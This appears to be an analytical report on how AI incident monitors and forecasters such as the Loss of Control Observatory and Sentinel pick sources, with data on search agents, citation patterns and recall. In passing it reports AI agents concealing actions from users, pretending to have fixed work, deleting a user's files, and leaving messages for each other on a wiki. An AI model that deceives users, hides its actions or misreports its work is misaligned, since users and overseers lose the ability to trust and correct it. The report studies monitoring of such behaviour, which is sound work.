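The observatory relies entirely on X, whose users include many technology professionals and AI enthusiasts. The researchers therefore expect the data to overrepresent coding agents and underrepresent ordinary chatbot use and AI in healthcare, education and government. Most of the cases from 2026 came from software developers. Other cases are missing because of confidentiality. For example, a developer at a bank may not be allowed to post a screenshot of the bank's code.

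Because the observatory relies on X, its count could also fall sharply without any improvement in AI if X charged more for access to its data or changed its search function, or if a third of the developers who use X moved to another site. X also has the same owner as Grok, one of the AI systems that the observatory monitors.

The researchers suggest adding Reddit, which would help, but Rowe and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues' much broader search found harms that a query about scheming would miss, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

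Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched eight Reddit communities for posts about agents handling tasks in ways their users didn't expect. The ClaudeAI community supplied 28 percent of the posts they collected but 46 percent of those describing a failure. LocalLLaMA, where people discuss running models on their own computers, supplied 30 percent of the posts collected but 13 percent of those describing a failure. This is poor evidence that Claude fails more often, since the two communities discuss different things. The researchers also looked for communities for other uses of agents, such as writing and administrative work, but found only tiny, largely inactive ones.

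Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents and concluded that Reddit posts are useful for finding types of failure but don't reliably estimate how common they are. The users thought that the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. This is a serious problem for monitoring scheming, because users can't post about actions that an agent successfully conceals from them. The observatory therefore mostly finds failed attempts at concealment, and a future fall in its count could mean that agents were behaving better or that they were hiding their behaviour better.

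Posts can also be wrong. The scoring model is meant to reject doctored screenshots, jokes and adverts, and it lowers the score when the user may have misread an ordinary error. The researchers acknowledge that some false reports will get through. In several of their examples, part of the evidence is that the AI "admitted" to a motive when the user confronted it. One agent confessed to a "control bias" in its technical advice. These confessions are weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything a user accuses it of. The paper discusses a similar weakness in posts that rely on a model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect what produced the behaviour.

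It is often hard to tell scheming from incompetence even when the facts are clear. Google's Antigravity coding tool deleted everything on a user's D: drive after being asked to clear a cache. The paper accepts that misunderstood instructions may explain this and most of its other serious cases. Sometimes the reported facts change after an investigation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* mentions a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Users who post within minutes of an incident have usually had no time to investigate.

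### What the comparison with the AI Incident Database can support

The researchers report that the AI Incident Database captured "only a small fraction" of the incidents they found, but give no number. They take this as evidence that news-based monitoring systematically misses scheming. They are probably right that there is a large gap, since few journalists would write about an agent that pretended to have fixed a dashboard.

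But the database's stricter rules on harm and evidence explain some of the gap. The observatory counts behaviour that did no harm, and a score of 5 allows for doubts about credibility. The database might therefore reject many of the observatory's 698 incidents even if somebody submitted them. Low overlap is also common between catalogues that use similar sources. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AI Incident Database records with "agent" in their titles, and found only six incidents in both, a fifth of the 30 different incidents recorded.

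The comparison also works in only one direction. Suppose the AI Incident Database held 40 agent incidents from the same five months, and 20 of them were among the observatory's 698.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the observatory's collection did the database have? | 20/698 | 3% |
| How much of the database's collection did the observatory have? | 20/40 | 50% |

The paper addresses only the question in the top row. The bottom row would give a rough estimate of the observatory's own recall, but that estimate would probably be too high because people on X tend to discuss incidents that have already made the news.

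METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agents that acted against their users' intentions, contains cases that a search of X would be unlikely to find. Of its 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

Developers' logs would be a better place to measure what the observatory misses. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes monitoring ordinary use of AI models, including use inside the companies that develop them, while protecting customers' privacy. A developer that found 1,000 incidents in its logs could check how many users had noticed and how many had appeared on X.

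## Sentinel: feeds, news searches and forecasters combined

X is only one of the inputs to Sentinel, a small nonprofit that watches for all kinds of global catastrophe, including wars, pandemics and those caused by AI. Nuño Sempere and Rai Sur founded it, and most of its forecasters come from Samotsvety, a group that won a major forecasting competition by a wide margin. Each week Sentinel publishes a brief that gives probabilities instead of incident counts. Its choice of sources therefore affects both which questions the forecasters think to ask and what evidence they have when they answer.

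### From two million items to a weekly brief

Sentinel's first system continuously searched the news for a set of keywords, passed the results to an LLM and emailed the forecasters anything the model flagged as urgent, according to Sentinel's *Foresight team* page. Sentinel says this was "overwhelming" at first. By November 2024, its tools were analysing around two million pieces of news a week (Munn, rai and NunoSempere, 2024, *Sentinel Funding Memo*).

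The code repository, Sentinel's *Eye of Sauron*, describes a later version with more steps:

1. A server collects items from all the sources.
2. LLMs discard the items that seem irrelevant.
3. Software groups the remaining items into clusters.
4. A person works through what is left in a plain text program and saves the items worth discussing.
5. The forecasters discuss those items, and the results go into the weekly brief.

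The fourth step is a quick and fairly rough manual filter. The program lists the items, and the reader can expand them to see summaries. The reader can dismiss a single item, a cluster or a whole page, or hide every item that contains a chosen word. The README recommends hiding by keyword as a fast way to remove duplicates, but this can also remove new information. For example, someone who had read enough about the Hugging Face break-in and hid every item containing "Hugging Face" would also hide a follow-up story that named a new victim.

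The README doesn't give the search terms or the instructions for the LLM filter, and it identifies the model only as one from OpenAI. An outsider who wants to know why a story never reached the forecasters would have to look in the code. Sentinel allows noncommercial use of the code, but running the server also requires configuration files, and the README suggests asking Sempere for their contents.

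### Which inputs are fixed and which are open

Sempere and Sur described their inputs more fully in a November 2025 fundraising post under their forum names (rai and NunoSempere (2025), in *Sentinel*). The account below draws on that post and the repository.

| Input | Fixed or open | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | Open search | The search terms, and what Google indexes |
| GDELT | Mostly open | The outlets in its worldwide index |
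| Wikipedia's current events page | Fixed | What volunteer editors add |
| One Chinese military news site | Fixed | What the site publishes |
| White House presidential actions, US weapons sales announcements | Fixed | What officials announce |
| CNN, Hacker News | Fixed | CNN's editors and Hacker News users |
| X | Mixed | The accounts that the software follows, and the forecasters' own browsing |
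| Reddit | Fixed in form, open in effect | The list of communities, and the budget |

An older copy of Sentinel's *Eye of Sauron* has a collector named "galerts". The name suggests Google Alerts, which sends users new results for their saved searches.

Reddit is the hardest source to classify. A list of 100,000 communities is technically a fixed source list, but nobody could know what most of them contain, and it works more like an index that the LLM searches by meaning. Sempere and Sur say they are "more excited" about sources like Reddit and X, where users pass on news from many other places, than about adding individual websites. But Sentinel's coverage then depends on what those users choose to post, much as the Loss of Control Observatory's does.

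The fixed feeds make up for some of this. A White House order appears on the official page even if no search term matches it. But feeds can fail unnoticed. When a website changes its layout, a scraper may collect nothing, and unless somebody checks, the failure can be mistaken for a week with little news. Munn and colleagues report that in 2024 the founders wanted money to replace "brittle web-scraping" with official data connections.

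### Events that could kill a million people

Sentinel defines relevant news as events that could kill over a million people, "and precursors thereof". Almost no event in a normal week could kill that many people, so Sentinel's choice of news depends almost entirely on what counts as a precursor.

Sentinel takes a broad view of which AI events could escalate. One example on its home page is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joking that "AGI has been achieved internally" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can). The joke harmed nobody and would not get into the AI Incident Database. But a group that forecasts catastrophes has good reason to notice it, because if the claim were true, it would matter far more than most recorded incidents.

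The rule works less well for slow developments. According to the README, LLMs filter the items before the software clusters them, so a report that matters only as one of hundreds has to pass the filter on its own. An article about a coding agent deleting one developer's files doesn't describe anything that could plausibly kill a million people. Three hundred such articles might show that agents are becoming harder to control, but the filter could reject each of them. A published total, such as the Observatory's count for July 2026, has a better chance of getting through. Sentinel therefore relies partly on other monitors to collect small events and report them together.

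Whether the filter keeps an ambiguous development depends on what the LLM treats as a plausible start to a catastrophe. An LLM can easily connect a new hacking tool to an attack on a power grid, but it is less likely to connect a change in how a bank approves loans, or a growing habit of asking chatbots for advice, to a catastrophe.

The people involved don't follow the rule strictly. rai and NunoSempere list cases of "AI psychosis" on Reddit among the threats Sentinel monitors, and Sentinel has also published forecasts about AI companions and addictive recommendation systems. But forecasters can only make exceptions for news that reaches them through the filter or their own reading.

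### What breadth costs

The November 2025 post includes budgets, which few monitors publish.

| | Late 2025 | With full funding |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for LLMs and data access | About $6,000 a year | $50,000 a year |
| Engineers | Half a full-time post | Three full-time posts, $360,000 a year |
| Forecasters | About $85,000 a year | $264,000 a year |

Sempere and Sur hoped to track about 100,000 subreddits (Reddit communities) and estimated that shallow parsing would cost about 50 cents per subreddit. If that covers one pass, parsing them all once would cost $50,000, the entire larger annual budget. Weekly passes would cost $2.6 million a year. At the 2025 spending level of $500 a month, Sentinel could parse 1,000 subreddits a month and would take more than eight years to finish the list.

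Sentinel has a cheaper model read everything first and pass only the promising material to an expensive one. This probably makes wide coverage affordable, but with the same risk of missing warnings as the OECD's pipeline.

Human reading time is even more limited. If forecasters cost $50 an hour, the 2025 budget would buy about 33 hours a week, shared among five people. If they spent all of that time skimming headlines, at ten seconds per headline, they would get through about 11,800 items, or one in 170 of the two million that came in. They also have to discuss the news and make forecasts, so the real share must be much smaller.

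Adding a source therefore means more reading for the forecasters or a stricter filter, even when the source's data are free. If adding Reddit doubled the number of items and the filter passed the same proportion, the forecasters would have twice as much to read. A stricter filter would save them time but exclude some stories that used to get through. The founders said in 2025 that they had not yet reached diminishing returns on forecasters' time, which suggests that more reading time might have been as useful as more sources.

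### One AI item, from source to probability

The April 20, 2026 brief in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) shows how AI news turns into a forecast. Its AI section starts with Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 and links to the company's announcement. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, so one forecaster hoped that it would not do much to advance AI-assisted hacking.

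The brief then covers Claude Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. Anthropic's chief executive had met officials at the White House, the Bank of England was testing AI risks to the financial system, and German banks were examining the risks too. The brief links to Reuters for all three.

Based on these and other developments, the forecasters estimated a 14 percent chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause over $15 billion in damage by April 20, 2027. For comparison, they cited three computer worms from the early 2000s (Mydoom, Klez and Sobig) that they believed had caused that much damage. They also estimated a 1.6 percent chance that a cyberattack would be followed within ten trading days by a fall of at least 27 percent in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

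Every source linked for the Claude items was a laboratory page or a wire story, so someone who read only the fixed list of laboratories, arXiv and wire services could have found the same evidence without a pipeline that handles millions of items. The forecasters' main contribution to these items was to choose a question and compare the news with past attacks. The links don't show how the forecasters first heard the news, and the wider search may have mattered more in other weeks.

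The forecasters' individual estimates ranged from 5 to 25 percent. A fivefold difference among people who had presumably read much the same material suggests that judgement mattered at least as much as sources. The brief gives no earlier estimate for this question, so readers can't tell how much the Mythos news changed anyone's forecast. Sentinel sometimes does publish earlier estimates. In an autumn 2025 brief, it put the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil at 52 percent, down from 61 percent the week before. If it did the same for AI questions and noted the news behind each change, readers could begin to see which sources affect the forecasts.

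### Watching events or watching indicators

The founders argue that this kind of monitoring handles surprises better than its main alternatives. The research groups METR and Epoch AI follow benchmarks and trend lines, work that rai and NunoSempere call immensely valuable in some futures but "too brittle" in many others. For example, a trend line for AI performance on software tasks won't show that people are developing delusions after long conversations with chatbots.

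The founders make a related objection to detailed scenarios, such as those of the AI Futures Project. Each scenario depends on a series of assumptions, so it can be unlikely even if every step is likely. Ten steps that each have an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, have only an 11 percent chance of all happening. The founders suggest alternatives, such as public anger about water use slowing AI down, or AI becoming important early through autonomous drones instead of language models. The 2024 memo adds that such models of the future have long feedback loops, so errors in them may take years to discover. A group that reads the news every week can correct itself sooner.

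The best argument for fixed indicators is that they measure the same thing each time. If a model completes longer tasks on an unchanged benchmark, the models have changed. If Sentinel's brief contains more AI news than it did a year ago, that may be because of a new feed, a different filter or a forecaster's new interest. Fixed indicators also produce questions with clear answers, so forecasts can later be checked against results. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR's benchmark. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 2037 for the public.

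Forecasters' record on AI also gives this side some support. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026), superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than experts did. Several of Sentinel's forecasters are superforecasters, so they may have made the same mistake despite following the news closely. But Todd's own March 2025 projections, which extended existing trends to the end of 2026, were also too slow.

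In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. They tried to be concrete and quantitative, even though that meant describing only one of many possible futures. Readers can check such a scenario step by step and can learn from the steps that fail, even if the full story was never likely.

Sentinel also depends on both of the methods it criticises. Judging that a news item is a precursor of catastrophe requires at least a rough scenario of how the catastrophe would unfold, and the April brief used a benchmark to judge how much a new model mattered. The disagreement is therefore about which method should get additional funding. Fixed indicators are the better investment for tracking how fast AI is improving. They would have been little help in finding the German wiki where OpenAI's agents left messages for each other,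 because no benchmark covers other people's websites.

### What a calibration score can't show

Sentinel publishes a calibration chart, which compares its probabilities with how often the events happened, and a Brier score of 0.1777. The score is the average squared error of a set of forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25.

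rai and NunoSempere say it is unclear what to compare their score with, because they don't select questions for difficulty. The problem is easy to see with numbers. If 23 percent of the events in a set of questions happened, someone who answered "23 percent" to every question would score 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177, about the same as Sentinel. If half of the events happened, the same score would show real skill.

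The score is also of very little use for judging forecasts of rare disasters, which are Sentinel's main concern. If an event has a true chance of 5 percent and the forecasters say 1.6 percent, their estimate is too low by a factor of three. But on average the error adds only (0.05 − 0.016)², or about 0.001, to the score for that question. Detecting the mistake from outcomes would take hundreds of such forecasts.

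If the filter discards the first signs of a crisis and no forecaster hears of them elsewhere, nobody asks about the crisis, so Sentinel makes no forecast and its score stays the same. Dropping half the sources could even improve the score if the remaining ones led to easier questions.

Munn and colleagues say that Sentinel's forecasters correctly anticipated the World Health Organization's decision to declare monkeypox an international emergency. Sentinel says that it had warning of Iran's strikes on Israel a week ahead and again the day before. These examples show that the system can work, but Sentinel chose them itself, so we can't tell from them how often it misses something.

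An outsider could estimate that from the dated weekly briefs by taking a list of major events from a source that Sentinel doesn't use and looking for the first brief that mentions each one. Wikipedia's current events page would be a poor choice, because Sentinel already reads it.

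## AI systems that write their own searches

People chose Sentinel's keywords, the OECD's concept tags and the Loss of Control Observatory's search terms before any search ran. A search agent is an LLM that writes its own searches, reads the results and chooses what to search for next. Some monitoring of AI incidents already uses search agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller's agent searched the web for phrases that OpenAI's agents had reused on the German wiki, and *Replication of Agentic Security Events* used agents to find its 199 incidents.

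### From one question to a few citations

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) describes a typical routine. Its system collects evidence on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For each question, an LLM writes up to four searches: one for the rule or source that will settle the question, one for the latest news, one for how often similar events happen, and one for reasons the likely outcome might not happen. If the results leave a gap, the LLM writes up to two more.

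A monitor could ask an agent which AI systems harmed hospital patients this week. The agent might search for "AI misdiagnosis lawsuit", find a product's name in the results and then search for that name. A keyword list can't do this, because the people who wrote it didn't know the product's name.

Four steps determine which sources an AI agent cites when it writes its own searches. The agent's wording determines which pages can match, and the search service's ranking determines which of those the agent tries to read. Some sites block the agent or don't load properly, and the agent cites only a few of the pages it reads. Anyone can inspect a hand-written query, but an agent may word its queries differently every week, so a monitor has to log them.

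The choice of search service strongly affects which pages a monitor finds. Tao and colleagues sent the same initial searches to four commercial services. For each question, a single service returned about 39 to 45 web addresses, and the four together returned 133 different ones. Four in five addresses came from only one service. A monitor that used one service would therefore find about a third of the pages that the four found together, although it would miss a smaller share of events, since several pages often cover the same event. Using more services need not cost much, as the whole study made 14,377 requests for about $130.

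### Which sources AI search cites

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations in answers that 12 models gave to real users between March and May 2025. Only 9 percent went to news outlets, and the table describes those citations. The Gini index is 0 if every outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a few outlets get nearly all of them.

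| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters received 22.8 percent of the OpenAI models' news citations, and AP another 12.2 percent. An open search by one of these models would therefore partly reproduce a fixed list of wire services. Someone who already reads the wires and adds an agent to catch stories the wires miss may get much of the same material.

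The near absence of right-leaning outlets could also affect which harms a monitor finds, because in the United States those outlets mention malicious use of AI more often than left-leaning ones do. But the figures for questions about AI incidents in late 2026 could be quite different, because the users in Yang's study asked about all sorts of subjects and the companies have since replaced the models.

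Asking in another language may not help much. Yang summarises a study in which Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages. In all five, Copilot relied heavily on English-language sources from Britain and the United States. If newer agents behave the same way, an agent asked in Albanian might still have missed the local reports of Kosovo's election videos.

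In *Synthetic Sources?*, a newer audit that covers more than news, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four services cited 26,266 different pages, and the 25 most cited sites received 23.8 percent of the citations. Wikipedia came first, government sites were also cited often, and few news outlets made the top 25. The services cited 59 percent of sites only once. An agent can therefore reach obscure sites that no fixed list would include, but a monitor can't count on it to check any particular site again the next week.

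Some answers contain no citations. *Synthetic Sources?* found this in 8.8 percent of responses. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of repeated queries to AI search engines about brands and products, found that only 42 percent of ChatGPT's runs produced a citation. A monitor should discard answers without citations, since the model may have relied on its training data, which contains no news from this week.

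### Pages that an agent can't read

Websites use a file called robots.txt to list the automated readers, or crawlers, they want to keep out. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined these files on thousands of news sites. Among reputable sites, 60.0 percent disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23 percent in September 2023. Only 9.1 percent of misinformation sites did so. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, found a similar gap among 9,611 publishers. Of the most factual outlets, 47 percent restricted an AI crawler, compared with 8 percent of the least factual.

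If every agent obeyed these files, AI search would lose much of the best reporting while keeping most of the worst. The actual loss is smaller, partly because many publishers object more to AI training than to AI search. The most factual outlets in Zhu's data were 18 percentage points more likely to restrict a company's training crawler than its search crawler.

Some agents also ignore robots.txt. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own websites, asked AI search services about the pages and logged every request. Anthropic's service checked robots.txt, while OpenAI's and xAI's did not honour it. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a user's question triggers the visit. If a local newspaper uses robots.txt to block all AI readers, a monitor built on Claude could lose access to that newspaper while one built on ChatGPT keeps it.

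Citation data also suggest that blocking keeps fewer sites out of AI answers than it seems to. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, a small study by a marketing firm, found that 70.6 percent of the top news sites that block ChatGPT's live reader still appeared among AI citations. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) examines Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. Since August 31, 2026, any site has been able to opt out of the Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search. A week after that date, they still cited more than 99.5 percent of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers.

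Licensing deals make an agent's access to news depend on which company built it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other papers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other popular ones. Two agents could therefore give different answers to the same question about AI incidents because only one of their developers had paid for access to a newspaper. Such deals may also help explain the concentration in Yang's data, since AP has an agreement with OpenAI.

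Paywalls block agents as they do other monitors. They are harder to get around than robots.txt because the server doesn't send the text to anyone without a subscription.

Agents also miss text on pages that site owners haven't tried to block. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's service refused 98 percent of public XML files, a format many sites use for the feeds and sitemaps that list their newest pages. None of the three services read text that a page adds with JavaScript, so an incident database that loads its records this way would look empty to them. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a long page and didn't mention the rest.

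Stored copies of pages also cause delays. After a page changed, OpenAI's service kept using the old version for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's for a day or more. Anthropic's service also stored failures, and it reported a repaired page as broken throughout a test of about 11 hours. A day's delay hardly affects a weekly count, but it makes an agent a poor tool for detecting when a laboratory edits a safety policy. A page-change tracker that downloads the page directly avoids the problem.

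### Machine-written pages

Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the 19,154 cited pages they could download through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. It classified about 16 percent as AI-written. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8 percent, followed by Gemini (14.7 percent), Perplexity (9.4 percent) and ChatGPT (7.3 percent).

These figures are probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on a test set of 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts. But when Allaham and Diakopoulos gave it 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, it classified about 31 percent of them as human-written. An AI-written page can also be accurate, and some of the pages were on government sites.

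The audit doesn't measure how many of these pages rewrite somebody else's report, and such rewrites are the main danger for a monitor. If ten sites rewrite one local story about a chatbot, an agent may treat them as ten confirmations, and a monitor that counts pages could record ten incidents. Text-matching software may miss these duplicates because their wording differs, and a rewrite that gets the company's name wrong can look like a new event. Tracing each claim to the earliest report is slower, but it gives a better idea of how many people saw the evidence themselves.

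Blocking could make this worse. If an agent can't open the original article but can open ten rewrites of it, the monitor will cite the rewrites.

### How much searching helps a forecaster

Forecasting provides some of the best evidence on how much the choice of search matters, because forecasting questions eventually have known answers, unlike searches for incidents.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an LLM forecasting system on past questions from a public benchmark. It compared the system's Brier scores (lower is better) using two search services, with and without follow-up searches.

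| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Service B, about three searches and no follow-up | 0.1217 |
| Service B, agent plans its own searches | 0.1182 |
| Service A, about three searches and no follow-up | 0.1174 |
| Service A, agent plans its own searches | 0.1140 |

Changing the search service helped about as much as letting the agent run follow-up searches. The weakest search method was hardly better than no search, which may explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from searching. Another reason is that many of those studies gave the model the prediction market's price, which already reflects much of the news. In *AIA Forecaster*, giving the model the price without search closed about 42 percent of the gap between a model with no search and one that planned its own searches.

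Repeated searching seems important. When GPT-5.5 could make only one search per question in *FutureSim* (2026), its probabilities scored much worse than a simple reference forecast.

Tao and colleagues collected their evidence while 150 forecasting questions were still open, so none of it could contain the answers. Without search, none of their models beat a forecaster who always answers 50 percent. With search, all improved, though not all significantly, and all still did worse than the market. Switching the search service changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of four models given the same evidence.

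Most of the 0.043 comes from the weak results of one service, Serper, which returns Google's rankings. The models read only the text that each service supplied, and some other services supply longer extracts than Serper does. The difference may therefore reflect how much text the models received as well as which pages each service found.

The study also examined the forecasts that trailed the market most. An LLM judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. Often another service had returned the missing fact, or the agent had never searched for it. Sometimes the fact was in a sales tracker or dashboard whose contents the search services don't index. For one album that sold 61,000 copies, every service returned sales projections of at most 46,000, while traders were almost certain it would pass 50,000.

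In one of the misreadings, Claude Sonnet 5 took undated pages about a 2018 American football win to be about the coming match. A monitor that made the same mistake would report an old incident as new. Only 36.8 percent of the documents in the study had a publication date, so an agent often has to guess when a page was published.

### Searching the past with today's search engine

Someone who starts a monitor in December 2026 may want to fill in earlier months, or to test whether the agent would have caught a past event. Both require a search that returns only what was available at the time, and search engines' date filters don't do this well.

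*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of date-limited searches that reveal later information. A Google search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. Checking the pages' dates more carefully wouldn't help, because the pages may really be that old and the later information is in how they are ranked.

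El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common leaks are by searching Google for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions with known answers had opened. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41 percent, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 percent. The leaks came from old pages that publishers had updated, links to new stories beside old ones, and pages with the wrong date. On questions from 2025, a model's Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most.

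Tao and colleagues found the same problem in newer search services. They repeated searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, using date filters. The results almost gave away the answer for 43 percent of questions with Serper, 60 percent with Tavily and 92 percent with Exa.

*AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65 percent of its search results leaked. Because an agent reads many results, its chance of seeing at least one leak is higher. If leaks were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9835^100, or about 81 percent, for an agent that read 100 results.

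A test run today would therefore overstate how likely an agent was to find the Hugging Face break-in on July 16, 2026, because later articles and today's search rankings both point to the event. Counts for past months have a related bias toward incidents that became famous, since incidents that nobody mentioned again are harder to find. A monitor can avoid these problems from now on by saving each search, its results and the time it ran, as Tao and colleagues did, but it can't recover the results it would have seen in earlier months.

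### What repeated runs do to a weekly count

An agent can return different results even when nothing has happened in between. The usual measure of agreement between two runs is the Jaccard index:

overlap = items in both lists / items in either list

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each, from two countries, and collected 60,000 responses. Two answers to the same question had an average overlap of 0.60, and 32 percent of the time they put a different item first. ChatGPT and Perplexity gave more similar answers when they used the same search query, but their answers still differed, so saving the query doesn't make a result repeatable.

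The cited sources vary more than the answers. In *Don't Measure Once*, runs on the same day cited sources that overlapped by 0.32 to 0.43 on average. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found typical overlaps in cited sites of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

A simplified model gives an idea of what this does to a count. Suppose that each run finds each incident with the same probability p, independently of other runs. The expected overlap is then roughly:

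overlap = p / (2 − p)

An overlap of 0.40 corresponds to a p of about 0.57. If 40 incidents can be found every week, a weekly run will find 23 on average. Chance alone will often change the count by four or five from one week to the next, and by more than nine about one time in 20. A rise from 19 incidents to 27 would therefore be weak evidence that anything had changed.

Merging several runs reduces the noise. In the same model, three runs together would find 92 percent of the incidents. But a monitor that switched from one run a week to three would record a 61 percent rise in incidents in the week it switched, so it needs to keep the number of runs constant.

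Some real incidents are easier to find than others. An agent will probably find a widely reported break-in on every run, even if it cites different articles each time. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) supports this. The links in Google's AI Overviews overlapped by only 18 percent between two rounds of searches about two months apart, but the topics they covered stayed largely the same. The count of major incidents may therefore be fairly stable while the count of obscure ones varies between runs. Extra runs can't find incidents that are missing from the search index.

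More runs also don't help when the agent itself changes. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching between ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity altered the answers more than asking the same one again, especially for open-ended questions. "What AI incidents happened this week?" is one such question. As with the OECD's pipeline, counts may shift when a company replaces the model or search index behind its agent. If the company still offers both versions, a monitor can run them side by side for a few weeks. Otherwise, it should start a new series from the date of the change.

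## Experiments that measured what lists and queries miss

None of the AI monitors described so far appears to have measured its recall against a complete set of events, because nobody has such a set. Researchers in medicine and political science have come closer by taking a body of text in which they knew nearly all the relevant items and checking how many a search found.

### Reading journals cover to cover

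A systematic review in medicine tries to collect every study on a question, especially randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Reviewers can query a database such as MEDLINE, or they can read every page of a chosen set of journals, including the letters and conference abstracts. The second method, called handsearching, uses a fixed source list with no filter except the reader's judgement.

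*Handsearching versus electronic searching to identify reports of randomized trials* (Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) combined 34 studies that had tried both methods. The work was for Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews.

| Method | Share of known trial reports found |
|---|---|
| Handsearching | 92–100% |
| PsycINFO database | 67% |
| MEDLINE database | 55% |
| Embase database | 49% |
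| Cochrane's standard query for trials | 80% |
| Complex queries, including Cochrane's | 65% |
| Simple queries | 42% |

"Known" here means that at least one method found the report. The total excludes trials that both methods missed, so true recall could be lower in every row.

The share of trials found depended as much on the type of report as on the query. Complex queries found 82 percent of trials published as full articles, and database searches found more of the trials in English-language journals (62 percent) than in journals in other languages (39 percent). An AI monitor that tests its search terms on long English news stories would probably overestimate the share of all relevant reports they find.

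The percentages are old. Hausner and Waffenschmidt, who appraised the review, note that its last search was in 2002 and that most of its comparisons used an early version of Cochrane's query. The review also didn't assess how important the missed trials were. Only about half of trials reported as abstracts later appear in full, so many of the missed reports may have been minor.

### Missing from the index or missed by the query

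The reasons for the misses are more useful for AI risk monitoring than the percentages. *A comparison of results of empirical studies of supplementary search techniques* (Cooper, Booth and colleagues, 2017) collects these reasons from the original studies. One of those studies, also by Hopewell's team, compared handsearching with MEDLINE on 714 trial reports.

| How the 714 reports turned up | Reports |
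|---|---|
| Both methods found them | 313 |
| Only handsearching, and MEDLINE had no record | 252 |
| Only handsearching, though MEDLINE had a record | 117 |
| Only MEDLINE | 32 |

The query found 345 reports, or 48 percent. A perfect query would have found 462, or 65 percent, because the other 252 weren't in the database. Nearly all of those were abstracts or had appeared in journal supplements.

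An AI monitor can do the same check whenever it learns of an event it missed. If its news index holds a report of the event, the search terms or a later filter need fixing. If the index has no report, better search terms won't help, and the monitor needs another source.

In another study that Cooper and colleagues describe, a MEDLINE search missed 25 of 151 trials. Eight were abstracts or letters that the database didn't index. Another 16 had no suitable search term in the abstract or subject headings, and the search missed one for no apparent reason. A third study found that a whole journal issue seemed to be missing from MEDLINE. Someone who checks only whether an index covers a newspaper could easily overlook a missing issue.

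The searcher's skill also made a large difference. In a study by Adams and colleagues, an ordinary MEDLINE search found 18 percent of the trials with 40 percent precision, while a skilled searcher found 52 percent with 59 percent precision. Increasing recall usually lowers precision, but the better query improved both. Handsearching found 94 percent of the trials, but with only 7 percent precision.

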